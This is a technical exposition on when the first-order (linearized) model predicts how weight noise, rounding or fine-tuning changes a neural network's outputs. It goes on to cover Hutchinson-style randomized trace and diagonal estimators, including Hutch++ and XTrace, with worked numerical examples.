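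Proofs about ReLU networks therefore often begin by making the noise so small that neurons rarely switch on or off. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) does this for transformers by capping the standard deviation of the weight noise at a level that depends on the network's size, which keeps the chance of any relevant neuron switching below a chosen limit. When none switches, the error term from changed slopes is exactly zero. Noise that meets such a cap may be much smaller than the noise from 4-bit rounding.

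### Saturation and curvature

Tanh and the sigmoid are S-shaped functions that flatten at both ends. Tanh has a slope of 1 at zero but only about 0.01 at 3. A unit at 3 has saturated, and the first-order model gives its incoming weights a sensitivity ten thousand times lower than at zero, because sensitivity depends on the squared slope. If a weight change then lowers the unit's input from 3 to 1, the predicted fall in its output is 0.02 and the true fall is 0.23. If the input rises from 3 to 5, the predicted rise of 0.02 is four times too large. A low sensitivity at a saturated unit is therefore a reliable guide to the effect of small noise, but a poor one for a change large enough to bring the unit back to the steep part of the curve.

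Slopes also multiply from layer to layer. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so the product of the slopes along a path through ten sigmoid layers is at most about one millionth. Unless the weights are large enough to compensate, the network's outputs appear almost insensitive to the weights in its early layers.

GELU and SiLU, the usual activation functions in recent language models, resemble ReLU with the corner rounded off. GELU multiplies z by the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and SiLU multiplies z by the sigmoid of z. Both have slope 0.5 at zero. Their slopes rise slightly above 1 for some positive inputs (GELU's peak is 1.13) and fall slightly below 0 for some negative inputs. Because the slope changes continuously instead of jumping at zero, the first-order model makes a small error even for small weight changes.

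With a smooth activation such as GELU, adding a second-order term can correct most of the error. Suppose the second hidden unit of the running example used GELU. Lowering w₂ from 0.1 to −0.2 would lower its output by 0.1381, but the first-order model predicts 0.1739. Adding the second-order term, which is half the second derivative times the squared change, brings the prediction to 0.1383. This doesn't work for ReLU because ReLU's second derivative is zero on both sides of the corner, so the second-order term at w₂ = 0.1 is zero however close the corner is.

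### Layers that couple their units

So far each unit's slope has depended only on its own input, so D_l was diagonal. In softmax and normalization layers, each output depends on several inputs, so the derivatives form a full matrix. That matrix can replace D_l in the backward factor, and the product form still holds for a dense layer that is applied only once.

Attention layers in transformers apply the softmax to a list of scores to get attention weights p, which determine how much one token draws on each of the others. The derivative of pᵢ is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) with respect to its own score and −pᵢpⱼ with respect to the score of token j. With two tokens, these derivatives have size 0.25 when the scores are equal but only 0.0066 when the scores differ by 5, so softmax saturates much as tanh does. If rounding then narrows the gap from 5 to 2, the smaller attention weight rises by 0.113, while the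 first-order estimate of the rise is 0.020.

Normalization layers divide a vector by a measure of its size. A simple version scales (3, 4), which has length 5, to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Adding (0.3, 0.4) to the original vector doesn't change the result, because it changes only the vector's length. Adding (−0.04, 0.03), which is perpendicular to the original vector, moves the result by 0.01. For a vector half as long, the same addition moves the result by 0.02. The derivative is inversely proportional to the length of the incoming vector, and it predicts the effect of a change poorly once the change is comparable to that length.

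Normalization layers bring back the scaling problem from ReLU networks. Multiplying all the weights that feed a normalization layer by 10 doesn't change the function, but it divides the derivatives with respect to those weights by 10 and their raw sensitivities by 100. Batch normalization is an exception after training, because it then divides by stored constants and acts as a fixed linear step.

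### What the first-order model leaves out

For a smooth network, the change in output k is

(Jδ)_k + ½ δᵀ(∇²f_k)δ + terms with three or more factors of δ,

where ∇²f_k is the matrix of second derivatives of that output with respect to the weights. Under the first-order model, noise with mean zero leaves the average output where it was. The second-order term shifts the average by

½ tr(∇²f_k C),

by the same rearrangement that gave tr(GC). For the GELU unit at 0.1 with σ = 0.1, the shift is about 0.004. ReLU has a shift as well, although its second derivative doesn't show it. In the running example with σ = 0.1, the average of h₂ rises by 0.0083, because zero cuts off the largest falls and leaves the largest rises alone. ReLU is convex, so zero-mean noise in its input can only raise its average output or leave it unchanged.

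Like a bias in the weight changes, such a shift can affect the output more than noise does when it recurs across a layer, even if the noise in each unit is larger. If an output sums 1,000 of these GELU units, each with an outgoing weight of 0.01, the independent noise moves it by about 0.018 and the shifts move it by 0.04. If the outgoing weights had mixed signs, most of the shift would cancel.

The first-order prediction is more accurate for the expected squared output change than for the mean change. If the noise is symmetric around zero, the product of the first-order and second-order terms averages to zero because it has three factors of δ. The leading correction is proportional to σ⁴ and the prediction to σ², so halving the noise cuts the relative error to a quarter. The correction can be negative or positive. A tanh unit at zero gives an expected squared change of about σ² − 2σ⁴, which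 is 2% below the prediction at σ = 0.1. A unit that computes z + z² gives σ² + 3σ⁴, which is 3% above the prediction at the same σ.

Large ReLU networks always have some units with inputs near zero, and the number close enough for the noise to push them across zero is roughly proportional to σ. The relative error should therefore shrink only in proportion to σ.

### Bounds on the error

A smooth network also allows a guarantee. Suppose the Jacobian is Lipschitz with constant L_J, which means that moving the weights by a distance r changes J by at most L_J r. As the weights travel in a straight line from w to w + δ, the Jacobian differs from its starting value by at most L_J t‖δ‖ after a fraction t of the journey. Multiplying this by ‖δ‖ and adding it up over the journey gives

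‖linearization error‖ ≤ (L_J/2)‖δ‖².

For y = w₁w₂, the constant is 1 and the error is exactly δ₁δ₂, which reaches the bound when the two changes are equal. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (Bernstein, 2023) proves the corresponding bound for a loss function. *SteerQuant* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which rounds models that control robots, applies this bound to changes in a layer's output instead of its weights.

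L_J is hard to compute for a large network, and it doesn't exist for ReLU, because ReLU's slope jumps at zero. El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2019) exclude ReLU from their error guarantees in *The Probabilistic Fault Tolerance of Neural Networks in The Continuous Limit* because the Taylor approximation fails for it.

Another kind of bound doesn't use derivatives, so it applies to ReLU. *Formalizing Generalization and Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsu and colleagues, 2021) bounds how much the margin, the difference between two of the network's outputs, can change when each weight in one layer changes by at most ε. The bound is ε times the size of the layer's input times norms of all the later weight matrices. It has the same structure as the layer Jacobian, but with every activation slope replaced by 1, the largest slope the paper's assumptions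 allow.

For the first layer of the running example, the bound on the change in y₂ − y₁ is 3ε. The margin is 0.8, so changing each weight by less than 0.267 cannot reverse the order of the outputs. The bound is exact in this case because the weights (0.733, 0.367) make the two outputs equal. In deep networks, the product of norms can become very large. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that similar bounds for changes in the input grow exponentially with depth, because the norms of weight matrices are rarely below 1.

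### Products between layers

Removing every activation function still wouldn't make the network linear in its weights. With two layers, the change is

(W₂ + Δ₂)(W₁ + Δ₁)x − W₂W₁x = Δ₂W₁x + W₂Δ₁x + Δ₂Δ₁x.

The first-order model includes the first two terms and omits the third, which multiplies the changes to the two layers. Attention has a similar product within a single layer, because each score multiplies the outputs of two weight matrices.

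Bernstein bounds the effect of these products in deep linear networks, which consist of weight matrices with no activation functions between them. Let r_l be the relative change in layer l, measured as the largest factor by which the change ΔW_l can stretch a vector, divided by the largest factor by which W_l can. Let F be the product of the layers' stretch factors, times the length of the input. Then

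‖output change‖ ≤ F × [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_L) − 1]

‖linearization error‖ ≤ F × [(1 + r₁)(1 + r₂) … (1 + r_L) − 1 − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_L)].

Multiplying out the brackets shows where this comes from. The 1 is the original network, the single factors r_l are the first-order changes, and what remains is every product of changes in two or more layers. If every layer changes by 1%, the bounds are as follows:

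| Layers | First-order part (× F) | Bound on linearization error (× F) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.0046 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The relative change per layer has to shrink in inverse proportion to the number of layers for the guarantee not to weaken with depth. With r_l = η/L, the bound on the linearization error is at most F(e^η − η − 1) at any depth. Bernstein uses this to set the size of training steps, and found that the resulting rule also worked for ReLU networks in experiments on CIFAR-10. This support is indirect, since the experiments measured training performance rather than linearity.

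The bound assumes that the changes in all the layers reinforce one another. The first-order estimate is far more accurate when the changes are independent noise. Take a chain of 100 layers with one weight each, all equal to 1, and give every weight independent noise with standard deviation 0.01. The first-order prediction for the expected squared output change is 100 × 0.01² = 0.01. The exact value is (1 + 0.01²)¹⁰⁰ − 1 = 0.01005, so the prediction is only 0.5% too low. In the table, the error bound for the same depth and relative change is 70%. For rounding noise, products of changes in different layers are therefore likely to matter much less than in the worst case. The estimate is less safe for fine-tuning and drift, which can change many layers in a coordinated way.

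### When width helps

The first-order model always becomes more accurate once the weight change is small enough. Widening the network can also help, if the change is spread over many weights. For example, if an output sums N hidden units, each with a coefficient of ±1/√N, we can move it by 1 by changing each unit's incoming weight by about 1/√N in the right direction. Each unit's second-order term is then of order 1/√N × (1/√N)², and the N terms add up to at most about 1/√N. The linearization error is therefore up to about a tenth of the output change with 100 units, and about a hundredth with 10,000.

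This is the idea behind the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the matrix JJᵀ over a set of inputs, which stays nearly constant during training if the network is wide enough. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a condition under which a network has an exact fit to its training data close to the fit that its linearization at the initial weights would give:

L_J ≤ 1 / (4 × distance × inverse sensitivity).

Here "distance" is how far the linearized model's weights must move to fit the data. "Inverse sensitivity" is one divided by the smallest singular value of the training-set Jacobian, where that singular value measures the response in the least sensitive direction of output space. The Jacobian must change slowly as the weights move, a small weight change must be enough to fit the data, and no combination of outputs may respond too weakly to the weights.

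Trained networks often violate such conditions over the whole of training. Misiakiewicz and Montanari devote their last chapter to tasks on which linearized training fails. But predicting the effect of a small change after training requires only that the network be nearly linear between the trained weights and the changed ones.

Arpit retrained three-layer ReLU networks, with 128 to 1,600 units per layer, on slightly noisy labels and compared the measured output changes with the first-order prediction. The prediction was close for the wide networks and least accurate for the narrowest. This is consistent with the argument about width, though linearization may not be the only source of error. The prediction also assumes that retraining finds the smallest weight change that fits the noise, which gradient descent may not do.

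Rounding differs because it changes every weight, whatever the network's width. If each weight has a relative error of 5%, the input to each unit also has a relative error of roughly 5%, so a unit in a wide network is just as likely to cross a corner of its activation function, or move along a curved part, as a unit in a narrow one. The independent errors of many units average out in a wide network, but the individual units are no more linear.

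A large change to one neuron can still have a nearly linear effect on the output if each neuron has little influence on it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues study networks in which each neuron of a layer fails with probability p and then outputs zero. If the network's output is the average of n neurons that all output 1, the mean error is −p and the variance is about p/n. If the output depends on just one of them, the variance is about p, however many others the network has. For smooth networks whose neighbouring neurons compute similar things, El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that first-order formulas give the mean and variance of the error, with remainders of order (p + 1/n)² and (p + 1/n)³ respectively. The result assumes failure probabilities of around one in a thousand or lower and at least about a hundred neurons per layer.

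### Separating slopes from values

Sotoudeh and Thakur's decoupled network removes the error caused by changing slopes by running two copies of the original network. The activation copy keeps the trained weights and determines the slope of every unit. The value copy replaces each activation function with its tangent line at the input that the matching unit receives in the activation copy. With ReLU, a unit in the value copy passes its input through unchanged if the matching unit is on and outputs zero if it is off.

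When both copies have the same weights, the value copy gives exactly the original outputs, because a tangent equals the function at the point where they touch. If we then change one layer's weights in the value copy only, the slopes and the other layers stay fixed, so each later step is linear and the output is an exactly linear function of those weights. This also holds for tanh and the sigmoid.

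In the running example, the activation copy keeps w₂ at 0.1, so the second unit stays on. Lowering w₂ by 0.3 in the value copy gives h₂ = −0.2, a fall of exactly 0.3. The first-order model's prediction, which was wrong for the original network, is therefore right for the decoupled one. Sotoudeh and Thakur use this to repair classifiers. Since the outputs are linear in the weights of one layer, linear programming can find the smallest change to that layer that corrects a given list of mistakes, or prove that no such change exists.

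The repaired model is a decoupled network, with two sets of weights to store and run. Applying the full weight change to its value copy separates two sources of error in the first-order prediction. The difference between the first-order prediction and the decoupled network's output comes from products between layers, and the difference between the decoupled network's output and the real network's output comes from changes in the activation functions' slopes. Because the method uses a decoupled network, it doesn't make an ordinary network linear. Even in the decoupled network, products between layers return when two layers of the value copy change at once.

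### Checking linearity on a real network

The simplest check is to apply a typical weight change δ, measure the true output change, and compare it with the prediction. Arpit approximates the prediction with a finite difference: run the network with 1% of the change and multiply the resulting output change by 100. The measure of error is

average of ‖true change − predicted change‖² / average of ‖true change‖²,

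taken over 128 training inputs. Arpit discarded runs with a ratio above 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 3% of the output change.

In the running example, lowering w₂ by 0.3 gives a ratio of 4, a clear failure. With GELU in the second unit, the ratio is about 0.07, which still fails. Lowering w₂ by 0.03 gives a ratio of about 0.0004 with GELU and 0 with ReLU, and both pass.

A finite difference can fail at low numerical precision. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring numbers differ by at least 0.4%. If δ changes a weight by 10%, then a step of 1% of δ changes it by 0.1%, which is lost to rounding. Running the check in 32-bit arithmetic or computing Jδ directly as a JVP avoids this.

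The test perturbation should match the real one in size and type. A network may pass the test with 8-bit rounding noise and fail it with 4-bit noise. In one experiment on noisy hardware (described in the section on rounding and pruning), the true variance was 1.7 times the prediction. An average over inputs can also hide a few on which the prediction is badly wrong.

Recent measurements on trained transformers are encouraging for small changes, but they use different yardsticks. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) gives first-order approximation errors around the pretrained weights for four language models, on a sentiment task and a coin-flip reasoning task:

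| Model | Sentiment | Coin flip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 0.0076 | 0.0065 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.018 | 0.0075 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.00077 | 0.0015 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 0.00074 | 0.00085 |

The two larger models have the smaller errors, which is consistent with the argument about width. But the four models also differ in training data and design, so the comparison can't establish that width is the reason. The results also concern fine-tuning, where weight changes are usually small and spread across many weights.

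Wang and colleagues provide a rougher test with larger disturbances. Their robot model produces its actions in five steps, and they added rounding error to the output of one layer, scaled up to half the size of that output. In the 24th of the model's 28 blocks, an error in the action tokens at the last step disturbed the final actions 42 times as much as an equally large error at the step before. Their first-order scores for ordinary rounding errors, combined over all the layers, were 47 times as high for the last step as for the one before. The two ratios cover different layers and error sizes, so their closeness is partly luck. But in both cases the last step is by far the most sensitive, which is what matters for deciding where to round more finely.

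*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) tests the first-order model on decisions rather than distances. It examines a method that adds random noise to a language model's weights many times, keeps the copies that perform best and combines their answers by voting. Over 32 random perturbations, the paper found that the first-order term alone reproduced 89.7% of the cases in which the noise changed the model's top-scoring choice. This is good accuracy for a method that ignores all curvature, but the percentage doesn't count false alarms, where the first-order model predicts a change that doesn't happen.

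## Hutchinson's estimator: a trace from random vectors

The first-order model turns the average squared output change into the trace of a matrix that is too large to store. Suppose A is a square matrix with n rows, and we can compute Av for any vector v but can't read A's entries. If eᵢ is the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, then eᵢᵀAeᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of A. Adding these entries gives the exact trace, but it takes n products, which for JᵀJ is one per weight. Hutchinson's estimator approximates the trace with far fewer products, often under a hundred.

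It uses a probe, which is a random vector v with mean zero and identity covariance, so that E[vvᵀ] = I. The estimate is the single number vᵀAv, and on average it equals the trace:

E[vᵀAv] = E[tr(vᵀAv)] = E[tr(Avvᵀ)]

= tr(A E[vvᵀ])

= tr(A I) = tr(A).

These are the same steps that gave tr(JᵀJC) earlier, with v in place of δ and I in place of C. The product vᵀAv is the sum of the terms aᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ over all i and j. Each diagonal term averages aᵢᵢ because vᵢ² averages 1, and each off-diagonal term averages zero because different entries of v are uncorrelated.

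When A = JᵀJ, the estimate vᵀAv equals ‖Jv‖², the squared output change that the linearized network gives for the weight perturbation v. Changing every weight by ±1 would ruin most real networks, but the size of the perturbation is not a problem here because Jv is linear in v. Drawing v from a zero-mean distribution with covariance C gives an estimate of tr(JᵀJC) instead.

In the running example, JᵀJ has rows (5, −1) and (−1, 2). The probe (1, 1) gives 5 − 1 − 1 + 2 = 5, and (1, −1) gives 5 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 9. Flipping both signs of a probe gives the same value, so a probe of random signs gives 5 or 9 with equal probability. The average is 7, which equals the trace, 5 + 2.

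Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026), in *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, attribute the modern form of the method to a 1987 report by Girard and mention versions from quantum physics in the 1970s. Girard needed the trace of a large matrix to choose how strongly to smooth noisy data, and estimated it using normally distributed random numbers. Hutchinson (1989), in *A Stochastic Estimator of the Trace of the Influence Matrix*, used random signs for the same problem. The journal printed an article with the same title the next year, so some papers cite Hutchinson (1990). Numerical analysts often call the method the Girard–Hutchinson estimator.

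### The variance of a single probe

Suppose that A is symmetric and that the entries of v are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment κ = E[vᵢ⁴]. The error of one estimate is

vᵀAv − tr(A) = Σᵢ aᵢᵢ(vᵢ² − 1) + 2 Σ_{i<j} aᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ.

Every term on the right has mean zero, and no two terms are correlated, so their variances add up. The variance of vᵢ² is κ − 1, and the variance of vᵢvⱼ is 1. Therefore

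variance = (κ − 1) × (sum of squared diagonal entries) + 2 × (sum of squared off-diagonal entries).

The second sum counts both aᵢⱼ and aⱼᵢ, which is why its factor is 2 rather than 4.

For Gaussian probes, κ = 3 and the variance is 2‖A‖_F², where ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm. For Rademacher probes, whose entries are +1 or −1 with equal probability, κ = 1, so the diagonal entries add no variance. The variance is then twice the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries.

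In the running example, where the trace is 7, the estimate from one Rademacher probe has variance 2 × (1 + 1) = 4, which matches its two possible values, 5 and 9. The estimate from one Gaussian probe has variance 2 × (25 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 62. The standard deviation is 2 with a Rademacher probe and 7.9 with a Gaussian probe.

If A isn't symmetric, the formulas apply to its symmetric part, (A + Aᵀ)/2, which has the same trace and gives the same value of vᵀAv.

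### Are random signs the best choice?

Any random number with mean square 1 has κ of at least 1, because κ − 1 is the variance of its square. κ equals 1 only if the number is always 1 or −1. So among probes with independent entries, Rademacher probes give the trace estimate with the smallest variance for every symmetric matrix. Gaussian probes give a variance that is larger by twice the sum of the squared diagonal entries, so the two variances are equal only if the diagonal is all zeros.

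People sometimes shorten this to the statement that Rademacher probes give the best possible trace estimate, which is false. One counterexample drops the independence of the entries. Draw v uniformly from the sphere of radius √n, for instance by rescaling a Gaussian vector to that length. According to Epperly and colleagues, the variance is then

2n/(n + 2) × (sum of squared deviations of A's eigenvalues from their average).

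In the running example, this variance is 6.5, which is worse than the 4 for Rademacher probes. But the matrix with 3.5 in both diagonal positions and 1.80 in both off-diagonal positions has the same eigenvalues, about 5.3 and 1.7. Its variance is therefore still 6.5 for probes drawn from the sphere, but rises to 13 for Rademacher probes.

Sphere probes have almost no advantage over Rademacher probes for large matrices. The two formulas imply that the variance with sphere probes is at least n/(n + 2) times the variance with Rademacher probes, a ratio of 1/2 for two weights and almost 1 for a million. Rademacher probes can have lower variance by any factor, since they give the exact trace of every diagonal matrix.

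A probe can have identity covariance and still give poor estimates. For example, it could have √n at one random position and zeros elsewhere. The estimate is then n times a randomly chosen diagonal entry, which is exact if all diagonal entries are equal. But if one weight in a million accounts for the whole trace, the estimate is zero 999,999 times out of a million and a million times the trace otherwise. Epperly and colleagues advise against such probes unless the structure of the matrix calls for them.

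An estimate can be badly wrong even when its variance is small. Suppose the running example had only its first output, y₁, whose gradient is (1, 1). All four entries of JᵀJ are then 1, and the trace is 2. A Rademacher probe gives 4 or 0 with equal probability, so three probes have a one in eight chance of giving an estimate of zero. Gaussian probes have twice the variance here, but they almost never give an estimate so close to zero. For any matrix of the form JᵀJ, Epperly and colleagues show that three Gaussian probes give the Frobenius norm of J to within a factor of ten with probability at least 99.9%. That is a factor of a hundred in the trace, so the guarantee is useful mainly as a safety check. Avron and Toledo, in *Randomized Algorithms for Estimating the Trace*, compared methods by the number of probes they need instead of by variance, and the method with the best bound wasn't the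 one with the smallest variance.

### How many probes to use

Averaging m independent probes divides the variance by m and the typical error by √m, so each extra decimal digit of accuracy requires a hundred times as many probes. In the running example, the average of 100 Rademacher probes has a standard error of 0.2, or about 3% of the trace. With 10,000 probes, the standard error falls to 0.02.

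Relative error has a simple bound when A is positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀAv is never negative. JᵀJ always qualifies, because vᵀJᵀJv is a squared length. Define the effective rank as

r = tr(A)² / ‖A‖_F².

It equals n if all n eigenvalues are the same and 1 if only one of them is non-zero. For Gaussian, Rademacher and sphere probes alike,

standard error / tr(A) ≤ √(2/(mr)) ≤ √(2/m).

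The last bound doesn't depend on the size of the matrix, so 200 probes are enough for a typical error of at most 10% on any positive semidefinite matrix.

Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any random quantity with a finite variance, turns the typical error into a guarantee. The relative error exceeds ε with probability at most 2/(mrε²). With r = 1, keeping the error below 10% with 95% probability takes 4,000 probes by this bound. Meyer, Musco and colleagues (2020) give a sharper result in *Hutch++* for probes with independent Rademacher or Gaussian entries. The number of probes needed is proportional to log(1/δ)/ε², where δ is the permitted chance of failure. Cutting that chance from 5% to 0.25% then only doubles the number of probes, while Chebyshev's inequality requires twenty times as many.

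Matrices with negative eigenvalues have no such guarantee. If both diagonal entries are 0 and both off-diagonal entries are 1, the trace is 0 and a Rademacher probe gives 2 or −2, so the relative error is infinite. The error is still small compared with ‖A‖_F, but ‖A‖_F may be much larger than the trace. This matters for diffusion models, which turn noise into images in many small steps. *StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026) describes how these models need the trace of a Jacobian at each step to calculate how probable an image is. That Jacobian is square but not necessarily positive semidefinite.

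The effective rank matters because a Gaussian probe looks the same from every angle. Measured along A's eigenvectors, its components z₁, z₂, … are again independent standard normal numbers, and

vᵀAv = λ₁z₁² + λ₂z₂² + … + λₙzₙ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues. Each z² has mean 1 and variance 2. With many eigenvalues of similar size, the high and low draws cancel out within a single probe. With one dominant eigenvalue, the estimate is little more than that eigenvalue times one very noisy number. Three matrices with trace 100 show the difference:

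| Eigenvalues | Effective rank | Typical error, one Gaussian probe | Probes for 10% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 eigenvalues of 1 | 100 | 14% | 2 |
| One of 50 and 50 of 1 | 3.9 | 71% | 51 |
| One of 100 | 1 | 141% | 200 |

Rademacher probes avoid the high relative variance caused by a dominant eigenvalue if its eigenvector lies along a single weight, because the matrix's large entry is then on the diagonal, and diagonal entries add no variance to a Rademacher estimate. They do little better than Gaussian probes if the eigenvector is spread over many weights.

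For one input to a ten-class classifier, JᵀJ has at most ten non-zero eigenvalues, so its effective rank is at most 10 and reducing the error to 10% takes at least 20 Gaussian probes. Random probes are a poor choice there, since ten vector-Jacobian products would give the exact trace. They become worthwhile with thousands of outputs, or when the trace is an average over many inputs.

The spread of the individual estimates t₁, …, tₘ also shows how accurate their average t̄ is:

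estimated variance of t̄ = (1/(m(m − 1))) × Σᵢ (tᵢ − t̄)².

This formula is correct on average for m of at least 2, but unreliable for very small m. With four Rademacher probes in the running example, all four give the same number with probability 1/8. The formula then gives an error of zero, although the true error is 2.

### Estimating the diagonal

Mixed-precision rounding and pruning need the sensitivity of each weight as well as the total. The same product Av provides an estimate of the whole diagonal. Multiply v and Av entry by entry, an operation written v ⊙ Av. With a Rademacher probe, entry i is

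vᵢ × (Av)ᵢ = aᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} aᵢⱼvᵢvⱼ,

because vᵢ² = 1. The second part averages zero, and its variance is the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries in row i. In the running example, (1, 1) gives (4, 1) and (1, −1) gives (6, 3). These average (5, 2), the true diagonal. Adding up the entries of v ⊙ Av gives vᵀAv, so the trace estimate comes free.

In large matrices, the individual entries are usually much noisier than their sum. Each one has to be picked out from the noise of a whole row. In the sum, the diagonal entries of a positive semidefinite matrix all add up, while most of the noise cancels. (Two weights are too few to show this. Both entries contain the same noise term, −v₁v₂, and the typical errors are 20% and 50% for the entries and 29% for the trace.)

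Suppose a network has 10,000 weights and 100 outputs, and that every column of J has length 1 and a random direction. All the sensitivities are then 1 and the trace is 10,000. The off-diagonal entries of JᵀJ are inner products of random directions in 100 dimensions, with a typical size of 0.1. One Rademacher probe gives:

| Quantity | True value | Typical error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
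| One weight's sensitivity | 1 | 0.1 × √9,999 ≈ 10 | 1,000% |
| Trace | 10,000 | √2 × 0.1 × 10,000 ≈ 1,400 | 14% |

Nearly half of the estimated sensitivities would be negative, which is impossible for a true sensitivity. Reducing the error of each estimate to 10% would take 10,000 probes, but 10,000 products with the vectors eᵢ would give the diagonal exactly.

For matrices of the form JᵀJ, we can use a better method. Weight j's sensitivity is the squared length of column j of J, and we can estimate it by computing Jᵀu for a probe u with one entry per output. Entry j of Jᵀu is the inner product of column j with u, and its square equals the column's squared length on average over probes. In the running example, u = (1, 1) gives Jᵀu = (3, 0), with squares (9, 0), and u = (1, −1) gives (−1, 2), with squares (1, 4). The average of the squares is again (5, 2).

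Epperly and colleagues recommend this method, which they call row-norm estimation, because one large sensitivity can't distort the estimates of the others. With m probes, the relative error of every entry is at most √(2/m), so 200 probes give each weight's sensitivity to a typical accuracy of 10%. The network in the table has 100 outputs, so its exact diagonal takes only 100 vector-Jacobian products, but for a language model with 100,000 logits the estimate saves many products.

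With a billion weights, a few estimates will be much worse than typical. A version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma bounds all the errors at once. For p weights and any ε up to 1/2, using m ≥ 6 log(2p/δ)/ε² Gaussian probes keeps every relative error to at most ε with probability 1 − δ. For a billion weights, 625 probes keep every estimate within 50% of the true sensitivity with 99% probability. That would be accurate enough to sort weights into a few precision classes, but not to rank weights with similar sensitivities.

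To estimate only the total for each layer, one can use probes that are zero outside a single layer. This removes the noise from off-diagonal entries that link different layers, but takes at least one matrix-vector product per layer. Numerical analysts use the same idea, called probing, for matrices whose large entries are in known positions.

### Hutch++

Hutchinson's estimator does badly when a few eigenvalues dominate. But a few dominant directions are easy to find, and once found, their share of the trace can be computed exactly. Hutch++, the algorithm of Meyer and colleagues, does this with a budget of m products, divided into thirds:

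1. Draw m/3 probes and multiply each by A. Multiplication by A stretches a vector most along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, so the results lean towards those directions.
2. Turn the results into perpendicular vectors of length 1, the columns of a matrix Q. These span approximately the dominant directions.
3. Multiply Q by A and compute tr(QᵀAQ), which is exactly the part of the trace that belongs to those directions.
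4. Draw m/3 new probes, subtract from each its component within the span of Q, and apply Hutchinson's estimator to what remains. Add the result to the exact part.

The average is still correct for any Q, because

tr(A) = tr(QᵀAQ) + tr((I − QQᵀ)A(I − QQᵀ)).

A poor Q only makes the second part larger, and so noisier.

In the running example, a first probe of (1, 1) gives A(1, 1) = (4, 1), so Q has the single column (4, 1)/√17. This direction contributes exactly 74/17 ≈ 4.35 to the trace, and the perpendicular direction, (1, −4)/√17, contributes the remaining 2.65. A second probe of (1, 1) or (1, −1) estimates this remainder as 1.40 or 3.89, so the total is 5.75 or 8.25. The error falls from 2 to 1.25, but this takes three matrix-vector products, and two are enough to find the trace of a 2 × 2 matrix exactly. The improvement can be far greater for large matrices.

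The reason is a limit on how large the leftover eigenvalues can be. If the k largest have gone, each of the others is at most tr(A)/k, since otherwise the k largest alone would add up to more than the trace. The others also add up to at most tr(A). Their squares therefore add up to at most tr(A)²/k, and ℓ probes estimate the remainder with a typical error of at most

√(2/(kℓ)) × tr(A).

Both k and ℓ grow in proportion to m, so the error falls as 1/m instead of 1/√m. This argument assumes that Q captures the top k eigenvectors exactly, but Meyer and colleagues prove that using the rough Q from a single multiplication changes only the constant. They also prove that no method relying on products with A can do much better on every positive semidefinite matrix.

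Epperly and colleagues derive explicit constants for Gaussian and sphere probes. By dividing the budget slightly differently, they need at most 5r + 2 products to reach a typical relative error of 1/r, for any whole number r. The table compares this with plain Gaussian probes on the best and worst kinds of matrix.

| Target error | Plain, one non-zero eigenvalue | Plain, 1,000 equal eigenvalues | Hutch++, any positive semidefinite matrix |
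|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 18 | 1 | 17 |
| 10% | 200 | 1 | 52 |
| 1% | 20,000 | 20 | 502 |

The last column gives an upper bound on the number of products, and Hutch++ often needs fewer. If the matrix has only one non-zero eigenvalue, the first product lies along its eigenvector, so the estimate is exact.

A small refinement called resphering often reduces the noise further. Step 4 removes part of each probe, which leaves the probes with different lengths and adds noise. Resphering draws the probes from a sphere within the remaining directions, so they all have the same length. In the running example only one direction remains, so the estimate becomes exactly 7.

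*Hutch++* also gives a version that can run all the products in one batch. *Improved variants of the Hutch++ algorithm for trace estimation* (2021) adds one version that runs until it meets a chosen error tolerance and another, Nyström++, that needs only one pass over a positive semidefinite matrix.

### XTrace, and when the extra work pays

Hutch++ uses some probes only to find the dominant directions and others only to estimate the remainder. XTrace (Epperly, Tropp and Webber, 2023) uses every probe for both. It draws m/2 probes and leaves out each in turn, using the others to determine Q and the one left out to estimate the remainder. It then averages the m/2 results. All the Qs can be derived from the same m products, so none has to be computed from scratch.

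The separate results also give an error estimate, using the same formula as for plain probes. The formula has weaker support here because the results aren't independent, but it seems to work in practice. A related method, XNysTrace, works only for positive semidefinite matrices but needs half as many matrix-vector products for an approximation of the same rank. XDiag applies the leave-one-out idea to estimating the diagonal.

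On an artificial matrix with exponentially shrinking eigenvalues, Epperly, Tropp and Webber found that the errors of XTrace and XNysTrace fell exponentially as the number of matrix-vector products grew. The 2026 survey by Epperly and colleagues includes a fairer test on a 4,096-row matrix from quantum physics, whose eigenvalues decay slowly, moderately or fast depending on the temperature. With slow decay, plain sphere probes reached three digits of accuracy, and the other methods were little better. With moderate decay, all the newer methods beat plain probes by similar amounts. With fast decay, XNysTrace was best, followed by XTrace, Nyström++ and Hutch++.

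For neural networks, memory is often the obstacle. Plain Hutchinson can discard each probe after using it, but Hutch++ and XTrace have to store Q. For JᵀJ with a billion weights, each column of Q takes 4 gigabytes, so 50 columns take 200 gigabytes. Working with JJᵀ, which has the same trace, shortens each column to one entry per output. But each product in Hutch++ still needs both forward-mode and reverse-mode differentiation, while a plain estimate of ‖Jv‖² needs only one of them. Hazelden found that, on a small recurrent network, Hutchinson-style estimators were faster for errors above about 0.2%, and Hutch++ was faster for errors below 0.1%.

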